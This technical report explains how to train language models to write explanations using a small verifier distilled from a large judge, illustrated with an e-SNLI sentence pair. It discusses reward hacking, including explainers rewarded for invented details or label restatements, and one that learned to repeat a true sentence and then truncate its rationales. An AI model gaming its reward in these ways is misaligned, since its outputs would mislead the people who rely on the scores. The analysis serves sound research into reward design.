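# Training language models to explain, with a distilled verifier as the reward

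## What a distilled verifier is and what it is asked to reward

A distilled verifier is a small machine-learning model that imitates how a larger one judges whether a piece of text is good. Developers build one to train a third model to write such text when the larger model is too slow or expensive to grade every attempt. In this report, the text is an explanation, or rationale, which gives reasons for a label, an answer or a decision.

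The method uses three models. The judge is a large language model whose verdicts on explanations serve as the standard. The distilled verifier is a small model that copies those verdicts. The explainer, which papers usually call the policy, is the language model being trained. The verifier gives each of the explainer's explanations a numerical score, and training makes the explainer more likely to produce explanations with high scores.

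### One pair of sentences, three explanations

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human-written explanations to a collection of about 570,000 such pairs. In one pair, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The label is contradiction, and the annotator explained that holding a stick involves using one's hands.

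Suppose an explainer receives this pair together with a target label, the label its explanation has to support. The target is "contradiction", and the explainer writes three candidates:

- "Holding a stick takes a hand, so the adult is not empty-handed."
- "The premise contradicts the hypothesis."
- "The adult is resting on a bench with the stick across their knees, so they cannot be walking away."

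We will call them the stick explanation, the restatement and the bench explanation. The stick explanation paraphrases the annotator's, and the other two are made up for illustration. The bench explanation reads well and supports the right label, but there is no bench or sitting in the premise.

A developer shows the judge the two sentences, the label and one explanation, and asks for a verdict, in the simplest case accept or reject. A competent judge accepts the stick explanation and rejects the bench explanation. The restatement is more a matter of policy. Camburu and colleagues counted template-like explanations as incorrect when they graded their data, and they had the 11% of the dataset that matched such templates annotated again. Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, were more lenient. They trained a small scoring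 model on ladders of five explanations per pair, and in their worked example the bare sentence "The premise supports the hypothesis" sits on the middle rung. Their best-performing scorer gave it 0.52, against 0.91 for a human-written explanation and 0.13 for a sentence about penguins. (That scorer learned from human and template explanations, with no large judge behind it.)

That example ladder has no bench explanation. Its two lowest-ranked examples are an explanation for the wrong label and the irrelevant one about penguins. A scorer can reject both without checking any detail against the premise. A fluent explanation that supports the right label with invented details is harder to detect.

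### Why the scorer has to be cheap

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The developer collects many explanations, gets the judge's verdict on each, and trains the small model to predict that verdict from the same input. The small model can then score new explanations without the judge.

The verifier's scores become rewards in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model produces its own text, receives a number for it, and shifts towards whatever earned more. Nobody has to supply an ideal explanation, whereas ordinary supervised training needs reference texts for the model to imitate. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes each choice of the next token (a word or word fragment) as an action and the finished response as a sequence of actions.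 If the verifier gives 1 to the stick explanation and 0 to the others, the explainer moves towards explanations like the stick one. If the verifier also gives 1 to the bench explanation, the explainer moves towards both kinds.

A training run produces many attempts, and each one needs a score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of grading medical answers against checklists. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $133.20 per 1,000 tasks, while Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, cost $0.45. At those prices, grading 96,000 responses, the number used in one of the paper's estimates, would cost about $12,800 with Opus and $43 with Gemma. Opus averaged 11.6 calls per task, one for each checklist item, so it would need around 1.1 million calls for the same run. Gemma cost less partly because it graded up to three items per call and used less reasoning, but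 mostly because its tokens are cheaper.

That study used Gemma off the shelf, and training with it as the verifier across medical, legal and financial tasks ended on average one point below training with the best verifier in the comparison. This raises the question of whether distilling a verifier is necessary, and a developer with a similar task might well start with an off-the-shelf model. The study did not train models to explain, however, so it doesn't settle the question for explanations. It also didn't include a run with Opus itself as the source of rewards.

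Distillation can reduce the compute needed for training. *DecomposeRL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) trained a model to check factual claims by asking and answering smaller questions about them. The original judge had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Replacing it with eight small classifiers trained on its past verdicts cut a training run from 240 GPU-hours to 48, plus 24 hours spent once on the classifiers. Average accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.8% on the familiar benchmarks, and by 1.5 and 0.6 points on the two unfamiliar ones.

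A verifier's speed matters as well as its cost, because training cannot use an explanation until it has been scored. In *VerIF* (2025), a paper on instruction following, the large verifier QwQ-32B delayed the computation of rewards because it wrote long outputs. A 7-billion-parameter copy ran on a single GPU and gave competitive results.

### Convincing, supported by the evidence, or true to the model

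An explanation can be good in at least three ways, and a verifier may reward one when its developer wants another. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader. Groundedness is whether the supplied evidence supports it. Faithfulness is whether it reports what produced the model's decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for separating plausibility from faithfulness. They gave the example of a text generator trained on human explanations, which produces plausible explanations with no guarantee that they are faithful. An explainer is similar to this. They also described a court that reads a model's prediction of whether someone will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since the court acts on it.

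Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, use "faithfulness" to mean, among other things, whether a search agent's reasoning makes proper use of the documents it has just retrieved, which is groundedness in the sense above. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the confusion to traditional text generation, where an output was called faithful if the input supported it.

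The bench explanation looks plausible at a glance but is ungrounded. The restatement contains nothing false, so a check for unsupported claims alone would pass it, yet it gives a reader no reason to believe the label. The stick explanation is plausible and grounded, but whether it is faithful depends on something outside the text.

A classifier might output "contradiction" for this pair because the hypothesis contains the word "empty-handed", whatever the premise says. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model that saw only the hypothesis still got 67% of labels right, because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. The stick explanation is unfaithful for the classifier that relies on "empty-handed", but faithful for one that relates the stick to the hands. A faithful explanation for the first classifier would be "the hypothesis contains a word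 that tends to go with contradiction", which would persuade nobody and has no support in the premise.

A scorer that receives only the two sentences, the label and the explanation therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because its input is the same in both cases. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argued that a person who could recognise a faithful explanation by reading it would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. The argument also applies to a judge model that reads the same text, and to any copy of that judge. Tests of faithfulness have to probe the model in some other way, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls their validity an open problem, since different tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

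What a text-reading verifier can reward, then, is plausibility and, if the judge really compares the explanation with the evidence, groundedness.

### Where the target label comes from

Bailleux and colleagues train the explainer by giving it a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, as with the stick pair, and having it write the reason for the label. A good result is evidence that the explainer can find a justification for a known answer, but only weak evidence that it would have reached the answer unaided.

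Alternatively, the explainer may have to support the model's own prediction. Camburu and colleagues used the correct label during training and the predicted one at test time. Their model labelled 80 of the first 100 test pairs correctly, but only about 35% of the explanations for those 80 were correct. In *CoRA* (2026), the judge scores whether the rationale supports the answer the model gave, without seeing the correct answer. A separate part of the reward covers correctness.

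Suppose the model wrongly predicts "neutral" for the stick pair and explains that a person holding a stick may or may not be walking away. The explanation is true and supports the prediction about as well as any could, but it leaves out the empty hands. A verifier that judges only whether an explanation supports the prediction might accept it. Camburu and colleagues would not, because they counted explanations as correct only where the label was correct. Both rules are reasonable, but a verifier trained under one will give the wrong rewards for a project that needs the other.

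An explanation of the model's own prediction may or may not give the model's actual reason for making it. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, point out that when a system picks a label and then generates an explanation for it, nothing ties the explanation to the reason for the choice. They doubt that generating the explanation before the label helps, because a model trained to explain the correct label must first work out which label that is.

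Their own system uses labels that the designer assigns. Three generators, one for each label, write explanations for the same pair, and another model compares the explanations and chooses a label. For the stick pair, one generator has to argue that the adult holding a stick is walking away empty-handed. Its output is the best case it could make for that label, and doesn't show whether any model judges the label correct.

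Advocacy can still be useful. In *CRAVE* (2025), a large model writes one rationale for calling a claim true and another for calling it false, and a small model reads both and decides. The reasoning tends to be strong for true claims and weaker, often less accurate, for false ones, so its quality is some evidence of the truth. Reward training could well make that quality less informative, because an explainer rewarded for supporting whatever label it receives has a strong incentive to make its weak cases look like its strong ones, or to signal the label without arguing for it, which is called label leakage.

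### From true quality to the verifier's score

The developer wants true quality, which can't be measured directly, so they use the judge as a substitute for it and the verifier as a substitute for the judge. The explainer learns only from the verifier. Plesner and colleagues describe a similar hierarchy, with an unattainable "oracle" at the top, frontier models below it as reference judges, and the verifiers that supply training rewards at the bottom.

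Errors can enter at the first link. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluating reasoning is hard even for people. Checks on judges also tend to be small. Plesner and colleagues had two experts review 50 checklist items graded by Opus. The experts found no errors, but a sample of 50 gives only limited reassurance. If a judge tends to accept bench explanations because they read well, a perfect copy of that judge will accept them too. Roy Dipta and colleagues warn that, in their own system, the judge's blind spots can pass into the trained model under sustained reward pressure.

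At the second link, the copy adds errors of its own, though some of them may cancel the judge's. If a judge disagrees with a human on 15% of explanations and the copy disagrees with the judge on 10%, the copy can disagree with the human on anywhere from 5% to 25%, assuming all verdicts are accept or reject. Zhou and colleagues report that their distilled verifier matched the judge on 89.9% of held-out examples. One author then labelled 100 examples by hand, and the judge agreed with 85 of those labels and the verifier with 91. A gap of six examples, based on one annotator who was also an author, is too little evidence that the verifier is better than the judge, but it was at least not obviously worse.

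A verifier's agreement with reference judges on a fixed set of texts doesn't reliably predict how well it will work in training. On the harder medical tasks in the study by Plesner and colleagues, Gemma 4 26B and the smaller Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges about equally well. Both had an F1 score of about 0.76 (F1 accounts for both missed and false acceptances, and 1 is perfect agreement). Training an 8-billion-parameter model with Gemma as the verifier gave strong results, but using Qwen3 8B as the verifier left the model worse than before training, for reasons the study doesn't establish.

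The running example shows one possible reason. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts bench explanations, which make up one in fifty of the texts in its test set. Its measured error is 2%. But each bench explanation earns full reward, so training makes the explainer write more of them, and soon the mix of texts in the test set no longer matches what the explainer writes.

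## Choosing what the verifier should score

Before collecting any verdicts, a developer has to decide what the verifier's score should measure. Training a model to explain well requires expressing explanation quality as a number, and researchers have tried several ways to do this. Some need a large judge, while others need only a small model that predicts labels or a human-written explanation for comparison. Most of them can rank the restatement or the bench explanation above the stick explanation, so it helps to work through an example first.

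### How probable the explanation makes the label

One way to test an explanation e is to give it to another model, together with the input x, and have that model predict the target label y. Papers call this model a simulator. The simplest score is the probability that the simulator gives to the target label, p(y | x, e), or its logarithm. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the logarithm as a reward for reasoning. It replaces the model's own answer in a response with the correct one, then rewards the reasoning according to the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.

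Suppose a simulator reads the stick pair without any explanation and gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.55. With the stick explanation added, the probability rises to 0.90. (All the numbers for this pair are made up.) A score of 0.90 would credit the explanation with the 0.55 that was there before it. The gain over the input alone does not:

gain = ln p(y | x, e) − ln p(y | x) = ln(0.90 / 0.55) ≈ 0.49

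The other two explanations might come out like this:

| Explanation | Label probability, pair and explanation | Gain over the pair alone | Label probability, explanation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stick | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Restatement | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Bench | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

Both bad explanations score higher than the good one. The restatement nearly names the label, so the simulator hardly needs the sentences. The bench explanation explicitly rules out walking away, and nothing in the score checks whether there was a bench.

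Subtracting the baseline helps when a developer compares explanations of different pairs, since an easy pair leaves little room for improvement. It can't change how explanations of the same pair rank, because ln p(y | x) is the same for all of them. The subtraction therefore does very little for a training method that only compares several attempts at one input, and gives it no protection against restatements.

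### Label leakage and three ways to handle it

The restatement is a case of label leakage, because it gives away the label without giving a reason. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used a wider definition, under which an explanation leaks if a simulator can predict the label from the explanation alone. By that test, about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak, as do about 85% of those in CoS-E, a set of explanations for commonsense questions. Even the stick explanation gives a strong hint with "not empty-handed". Penalizing every explanation that leaks in this sense would therefore penalize nearly all the good ones.

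Hase and colleagues therefore kept the leaking explanations but scored them separately. Their measure, LAS, starts from whether the simulator predicts the model's output correctly (1) or not (0). For each example they take the result with input and explanation and subtract the result with the input alone, which gives −1, 0 or 1. They average these differences among the leaking explanations, average them again among the non-leaking ones, and take the midpoint:

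LAS = ½ (average for leaking + average for non-leaking)

Weighting the groups equally keeps the much larger leaking group from dominating. But the measure is too coarse to grade individual explanations. On the stick pair, the simulator already picks "contradiction" with probability 0.55, so all three explanations score 0.

The simulator was a T5-Base language model, and three of the authors checked it by doing the same task on 600 examples. Their judgments of leakage correlated reasonably well with the model's (0.53), but their example-level scores correlated less well (0.29). Of the 214 explanations that the model classed as non-leaking, the human simulators found that 87 leaked. Crowdworkers also rated the explanations' quality, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked. This is partly to be expected, since good explanations tend to leak, but a developer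 who distils ratings like these may be training the verifier to reward restatements.

LAS measures whether an explanation helps an observer guess the model's output. An explanation can do this without being faithful, because the observer may guess correctly from a reason the model never used. Rewards based on counterfactual simulation come closer to measuring faithfulness because they test the observer's predictions on altered inputs.

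Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, objected that LAS fails when leakage is worst. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and the score is undefined. If all but one leak, that one explanation supplies half the score. Suppose the simulator is right 60% of the time without explanations and always right with the leaking ones, so the leaking group's average is 0.4. LAS is then 0.7 if the single non-leaking explanation corrects the simulator, and −0.3 if it misleads the simulator.

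Their alternative is to withhold explanations at test time. A student model trains on a teacher model's decisions with explanations attached, then predicts the teacher's decisions on new inputs without explanations. The explanations' value is how much more accurate this student is than one trained on the decisions alone. An explanation that only restates the decision adds nothing, because the student already had the decision.

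Pruthi and colleagues tried this on film reviews, where an explanation was a set of highlighted words. As a check, they included a trivial code that highlighted the first tenth of the review if the teacher's verdict was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. A student trained on 1,000 reviews agreed with the teacher 91.5% of the time without highlights, 82.8% with the trivial code and 93.9% with the words the teacher attended to most. One small recurrent network did better with the trivial code than without highlights (77.4% against 71.1%), but random highlights raised its agreement to 75.8%, so the extra training task probably accounts for most of the gain.

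The drawback is that each set of explanations requires training a new student. This produces one score for a whole method of explaining, but training an explainer requires a score for each attempt. The experiments also used highlighted words, so they are weaker evidence about free-text explanations.

*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) returns to the gain over the input and tries to remove the leak from it. It first trains a small classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone. The classifier is deliberately weak, so that it relies on giveaway words and misses the reasoning. *RORA* then measures how much each word contributes to the classifier's predictions across the dataset and marks the words above a threshold as leaking. Another model rewrites the marked words to suit each possible label in turn. The restatement might appear as "contradicts", "entails" and "is neutral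 towards", all with the true label, contradiction, still attached. An evaluator then trains on all the versions, with a penalty unless the same predictor works best on every version. Since the giveaway words no longer match the label consistently, the evaluator learns to ignore them.

They tested the score on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer:

| Explanation | Gain without leak removal | RORA score |
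|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer merged into a statement | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.038 |

Without the correction, a bare answer scored more than five times as high as the facts. With the correction, adding the answer barely changed the score, and the two empty explanations dropped well below the others. LAS was undefined for two of the four sets, as Pruthi and colleagues had warned.

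The score also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human raters did. On individual explanations, however, its correlation with the ratings was only 0.36, compared with 0.05 for an earlier method. That is good enough for comparing models but unreliable for a reward, which must be computed for each explanation. Jiang and colleagues also say that the score isn't sensitive to whether an explanation is factual. The bench explanation would probably keep much of its score, because "bench" and "knees" are not giveaway words. An explainer in training may also produce giveaway phrases that were not in the evaluator's training data.

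### What optimising for simulatability achieved

Hase and colleagues did train explainers against a leakage penalty. They rewarded an explanation for helping the simulator and charged it for what the simulator could guess without the input:

reward = α p(y | x, e) − (1 − α) p(y | e)

The rewards depend on the weight α. With α at 0.5, the stick explanation gets 0.10, the bench explanation 0.09 and the restatement 0. With α at 0.8, the restatement again gets the highest reward, 0.59 against 0.58 for the stick explanation. The penalty therefore keeps the restatement from ranking first only at the right weight. It barely lowers the reward for the bench explanation, and it removes most of the stick explanation's reward.

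One version of the training used an approximation to pass the simulator's error signal back through the choice of words. It produced a statistically significant improvement in only one of the four combinations of explainer and dataset. In that case, on natural language inference, LAS rose from −15.8 to −10.1 percentage points, so the simulator still did worse on average with the explanations than without them. In another case, the share of leaking explanations fell from 86% to 75%.

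The other version used reinforcement learning with the reward above, and training was unstable. For the explainer that saw the predicted label before writing, LAS fell from 4.3 to −0.6 on natural language inference and from −1.3 to −9.2 on the commonsense questions. The paper advises treating these figures with caution. They come from a small 2020 model trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, so they are weak evidence about how current methods would perform with the same reward.

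### Rating several aspects at once

The developer can add a second score to catch errors the first one misses, such as the invented bench. *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt, known as MaRio, that used four scores. The plausibility score came from Vera, a model that rates whether a statement fits common sense. The consistency score was how much the explanation raised the correct label's probability, as a plain difference (0.35 for the stick explanation). A diversity score penalised repeated phrases, and a correctness score checked the final answer. The explainer was a T5-Large model with 0.7 billion parameters, which first learned from rationales written by GPT-3. The researchers then marked each training sample to show how well it had scored, and at test time they asked the model for text with the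 highest marks.

On 67% to 83% of examples, depending on the dataset, annotators preferred MaRio's rationales to those of an explainer that had only the supervised training. They also compared MaRio with a model trained only on samples with correct answers. On OpenBookQA, a science question set, both models got about 66% of answers right. Annotators still preferred MaRio's rationales on 70% of questions and the other model's on only 23%, so rewarding correct answers alone had missed much of the possible improvement in explanation quality.

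Ramnath and colleagues then tried adding factual accuracy, which would have caught the error in the bench example. They asked a larger language model whether each rationale was factually correct and used the probability of "yes" as the score. The explainer learned to repeat itself. When asked whether a snow leopard can swim, it wrote "The snow leopard is a cat" twice, which is true and scores well. When the team added the diversity score to stop the repetition, the explainer began leaving its rationales incomplete.

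*Can Small Language Models Help Large Language Models Reason Better?* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024) scored rationales on eight aspects, from factuality and logicality to fluency and readability. An 80-million-parameter model wrote the rationales, and a frozen 11-billion-parameter model used them to answer questions. Factuality and relevance were estimated from word overlap with the context and the question. The other six aspects shared two classifiers, because 100 labelled rationales were too few to train six. One classifier covered logicality, consistency and coherence, and the other covered fluency, naturalness and readability. Both were logistic regressions on weighted word counts, trained on 90 examples and tested on the remaining 10, of which they got 8 and 9 right. That was better than prompting the 11-billion-parameter model for the same ratings, but ten examples are too few to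 show much.

Training against these scores barely changed accuracy. On HotpotQA, which requires facts from several paragraphs, the share of exact matches went from 50.7% to 50.3% with the aspect rewards, and to 50.8% when a reward for correct answers was added. When Lee and colleagues sampled several rationales and kept the one with the highest rating, the share was 50.0%. Perhaps the ratings were too crude, or perhaps a well-written rationale doesn't help the large model much, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

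Some rewards still score surface features that are easy to compute. *Shielded RecRL* (2026), on explanations for recommendations, includes a length reward that grows until the text reaches 40 words and then stays level. It is meant to prevent verbosity, but a text of 400 words earns the same length reward as one of 40. Bailleux and colleagues instead combined agreement with the label, factual accuracy and relevance into a single ranking, whose order they fixed by design. A developer can't tell from a low score which of the three went wrong.

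For the stick pair, it would mostly be enough for a judge to rate whether the two sentences support everything the explanation claims about the scene, and whether the explanation gives a reason beyond the label. The bench explanation fails the first test and the restatement fails the second. If both ratings are pass-or-fail, the bench explanation still gets half the reward when the developer adds them, but none when the developer multiplies them.

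### Likeness to a reference explanation

Where human explanations exist, a developer can reward the explainer for coming close to them. The old way is to count shared words, as the ROUGE metric does. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, compared meanings instead. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters turned each explanation into a vector, and the reward was the cosine similarity between the explainer's vector and the reference's. Explanations in one field all resemble each other to some extent, so the authors subtracted the similarity to an average text from the dataset:

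reward = 4 × [cos(generated, reference) − cos(generated, average)]

The factor of 4 spreads the result over roughly 0 to 1. The model was trained to explain questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams, with added rewards for the right answer, the right format and a non-empty block of reasoning.

Three language models then compared the explanations in pairs. The model trained with the similarity reward reached an Elo rating of 1554, compared with 1507 for the ROUGE reward and 1481 for a reward taken directly from a large-model judge. On the usual Elo scale, the similarity-trained model would win about 57% of comparisons against the ROUGE version and 60% against the judge version. Accuracy was practically the same for all three, at 58%. The judge's scores made the worst reward of the three, which is a slight concern for anyone planning to distil a judge. But this result comes from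 one exam in one language, without human raters, and another judge or prompt might well have done better.

Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is only as good as the encoder and the references, and that a model could still game it. For the stick pair, an explainer could negate the annotator's explanation and write that holding a stick does *not* involve using one's hands, and the vectors of the two explanations would probably still be close together. A sound explanation that used different reasoning from the annotator's would lose reward.

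### Probability of a reference answer

Other work from 2025 drops the reference explanation and keeps only the reference answer. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trains models to reason about questions whose answers are too varied for a rule to check. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, then the method replaces that answer with the reference answer and averages the probabilities the model gives to the reference answer's tokens. To get the reward, it subtracts the same average computed without the reasoning and sets negative results to zero.

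Averaging the token probabilities matters for answers longer than a word. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and slightly different reasoning raises the first to 0.05. The product grows fivefold, while the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. When Yu and colleagues replaced the average with the probability of the whole sequence, accuracy on TheoremQA, a science benchmark, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%. Leaving out the baseline lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points.

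Other papers prefer log-probabilities. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls them generally more practical for long references, because the probability of an exact sequence can be close to zero. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that a model that starts with almost no chance of reaching the reference answer learns nothing from the plain sequence probability. Log-probabilities avoid this problem but bring back some of the sensitivity to a single unlikely token.

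Yu and colleagues had people mark responses to 100 questions as correct or incorrect. They then compared their reward, which is based on a language model's probabilities, with the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that other researchers had distilled from Gemini 2.0. The probabilities separated correct from incorrect responses better than the verifier did, even when they came from a model with half a billion parameters, so a distilled verifier isn't automatically the best small scorer. However, nobody rated how well the reasoning worked as an explanation.

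Yu's model also reasons without access to the answer, so stating one raises the reward only if the guess is right. An explainer given the target label lacks this safeguard, because it can state the label at no risk. With a one-word label, the RLPR reward is the difference in label probability, which is higher for the restatement (0.44) than for the stick explanation (0.35). One way to prevent this is to hide the decision from the explainer, as a flow-matching reward does.

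### Whether a student can follow it

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a model that does see the answer. Their teacher receives a problem together with its solution and writes an explanation that connects the two. A student model then reads the problem and the explanation, and the reward has two parts:

reward = (student's log-probability of the solution) − λ × (KL distance between teacher and student over the explanation)

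The first part of the reward is the familiar label score, applied to a longer answer. A teacher could raise this score by repeating the solution, and the second part is meant to prevent that. At each token of the explanation, it uses the KL distance to compare the teacher's probabilities, computed with the solution in view, with those of a student that has seen only the problem and the explanation so far. A step that makes sense only to someone who knows the solution lowers the teacher's reward. Both parts also add the score of the worst single token to the average, because in a long text the average alone would barely reflect one baffling step.

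To check the reward, Cetin and colleagues sampled 16 explanations for each problem and ranked them by score. They then trained 16 students, the first on all the top-ranked explanations, the next on all the second-ranked ones, and so on. The correlation between rank and student performance was above 0.89. Explanations from a trained 7-billion-parameter teacher raised the average score of a student of the same size from 39.2% to 49.5% on three maths and science benchmarks. Polished reasoning from the far larger DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 46.6%. The students had no explanations at test time, much as Pruthi and colleagues recommended. Cetin and colleagues also report that some teachers became repetitive or wrote overly long explanations when the parts of the reward were out of balance.

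The KL term probably does much less to stop a teacher from restating the answer in a classification task than in maths. A student that has seen only a maths problem gives the full solution a very low probability, so copying it incurs a large penalty. On the stick pair, the student already gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.55. A teacher that is certain to write "contradicts" incurs a penalty of about ln(1/0.55), or 0.60, on that word and almost none on the rest. With only three possible labels, the student rarely gives the right one a very low probability, so the penalty for restating it is usually small. A reward that works for maths teachers may therefore still need a separate check for restatements when the answer is a short label.

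The table compares the scores, none of which measures faithfulness.

| Score | What it sees | What it cannot see | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label probability, or gain over the input | Input, explanation, target label | Invented details; the difference between arguing for a label and restating it | As a cheap check that the explanation supports the label, never as the only reward |
| Gain with a leakage penalty | The same, plus a guess from the explanation alone | Invented details; whether a clear hint comes from a sound reason | As one term among several, after testing the weight on known restatements |
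| LAS | Right and wrong guesses over a whole dataset | Differences between single explanations; anything at all if every explanation leaks | To compare sets that contain plenty of both leaking and non-leaking explanations |
| RORA | Input, label and explanation, with known giveaway words neutralised | Factual errors; new giveaway phrases | To audit batches of explanations before and after training |
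| Student accuracy with explanations withheld | What a student learned from a whole set | Which explanation helped | As a final test, when retraining a student is affordable |
| Separate ratings of several aspects | Whatever evidence the judge receives | Any aspect that nobody thought to include | As the target for a distilled verifier when groundedness matters |
| Similarity to a reference explanation | Two texts | Sound alternatives; small changes that reverse the meaning | When good references exist and most good explanations look alike |
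| Probability of a reference answer | Question, reasoning, correct answer | Whether the reasoning is sound | When the model has to find the answer itself |
| Student's log-probability with a KL penalty | Problem, solution, explanation, a student's predictions | Whether a human reader would follow; restatements of short labels | For teaching material with long solutions |

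## Distilling the large judge into a small verifier

Suppose the judge rates whether the two sentences support an explanation's claims and whether the explanation gives a reason beyond the label. The developer then needs to distill those ratings into a verifier small enough to run on every training sample. To build the training data, the developer samples explanations from the explainer, adds some deliberately bad ones, has the judge label them all, and cleans the labels. The developer then trains the verifier, calibrates its scores, and tests it on held-out cases and against human judgments.

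Four papers document most of this process. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu et al., 2025) and *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) describe verifiers trained to compare a response's final answer with a reference answer. *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (Ma, Xu et al., 2025) presents Search-Gen-V, which checks whether a paragraph of an answer supports a given fact. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2026) describes a model trained to score general chat responses.

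| Recipe | Source of labels | Training data | Verifier size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify | GPT-4o, with people checking disputed cases and hard maths | 43,204 responses | 0.5 to 32 billion |
| CompassVerifier | Votes among several models, then people | Selected from 1.3 million responses, plus synthetic cases | 3 to 32 billion |
| Search-Gen-V | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Answers to about 3,200 questions | 4 billion |
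| RM-Distiller | GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B | 10,000 samples | 3 billion |

None of the four verifiers grades explanations for a target label. Search-Gen-V comes closest because it checks whether a text supports a statement, which is also how one would catch the bench explanation.

### Collecting explanations and adding bad ones

The verifier will score the explainer's text, so most of the examples should come from the explainer, under the prompts and sampling settings that training will use. Text from other models helps too, because the explainer's style will change as it learns. Chen and colleagues collected 191,600 responses from 19 models on 24 datasets, using eight kinds of prompt, then selected from these.

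An untrained explainer may rarely make the mistakes that will matter later. If it never writes anything like the bench explanation, the verifier isn't trained to reject one. The developer can supply the missing mistakes by asking a large model to damage good explanations, for example by inventing a detail or reducing the reason to a restatement.

Training pairs for the verifier are better made with small edits than by adding unrelated bad text. In ordinary preference data, the better and worse responses often differ in length, formatting and style, so a student model can learn to rank them without judging their quality. In RM-Distiller, the large model repairs a rejected response with as few changes as possible. For example, one rejected response recommends L[0] for getting the last element of a Python list, and the repaired version changes only the index, to L[-1]. Adding such pairs raised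 the student's average on RewardBench, a test of preference judgments, from 72.7% to 76.8% with GPT-4o as the teacher. For explanations, the edit can instead introduce a single invented detail into a sound explanation.

CompassVerifier drew its bad examples from known failures. Experts checked 5,000 labelled samples and recorded why each wrong label was wrong. Liu and colleagues grouped these reasons into more than 20 types of error and wrote templates to generate training cases for each type. Training on these cases raised the accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter verifier from 84.0% to 86.4%.

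In the raw data for Search-Gen-V, 84.7% of the labels were "not support", 9.8% "support" and 5.5% "partially support", so a student could get most of them right by always answering "not support". Ma and colleagues resampled the data to change these shares to 49.3%, 28.1% and 22.6%. This forces the student to learn the rarer labels, but it also teaches the student to overestimate how common they are, which calibration later has to correct.

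### Labelling and cleaning

The developer can give the judge information that the verifier won't have. For e-SNLI, the judge's input could include the annotator's explanation as a reference for grading the explainer's. The developer would leave this reference out of the verifier's input, since new pairs won't have one.

Ma and colleagues used human experts to choose between two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Qwen was much larger than the student and labeled each case by several votes. On cases where the two judges disagreed, the experts preferred Gemini's label 281 times and Qwen's 225 times, with 31 ties. This is a modest advantage for Gemini, and the comparison does not measure mistakes that both judges made. When the team later scored Qwen against Gemini's labels, its average F1 was only 0.74, so a student trained on either judge's labels will learn quite a few verdicts that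 differ from the other's.

To clean the labels, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o label everything twice with different prompts. People then reviewed the training cases where the two rounds disagreed, the harder maths problems, and every case in the test sets. Liu and colleagues first had three smaller models judge the cases, and discarded those on which all three agreed as too easy to be useful for training. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the remaining cases under several prompts. Cases where its verdicts agreed went into the training pool, and people labelled the others. Liu and colleagues also used a third label, "invalid", for responses that broke off, repeated themselves or refused to answer. An explanation verifier could use such a label too, since a truncated explanation may contain nothing false.

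Voting removes random mistakes but not those the judge makes under every prompt. If a judge accepts fluent bench explanations under every prompt, the vote will be unanimous and nobody will look at the case. People should also check a sample of the unanimous verdicts.

Programs can also make labelling cheaper. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) replaced the judge's verdicts with programs that apply its criteria, and used them to relabel 20,000 pairs of responses at about a fiftieth of GPT-4's API cost. Reward models trained on these labels scored about four points higher on RewardBench than ones trained on GPT-4's labels. A program could probably recognise many restatements, but I doubt it would detect that the premise has no bench.

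### Why a correct answer is a poor label

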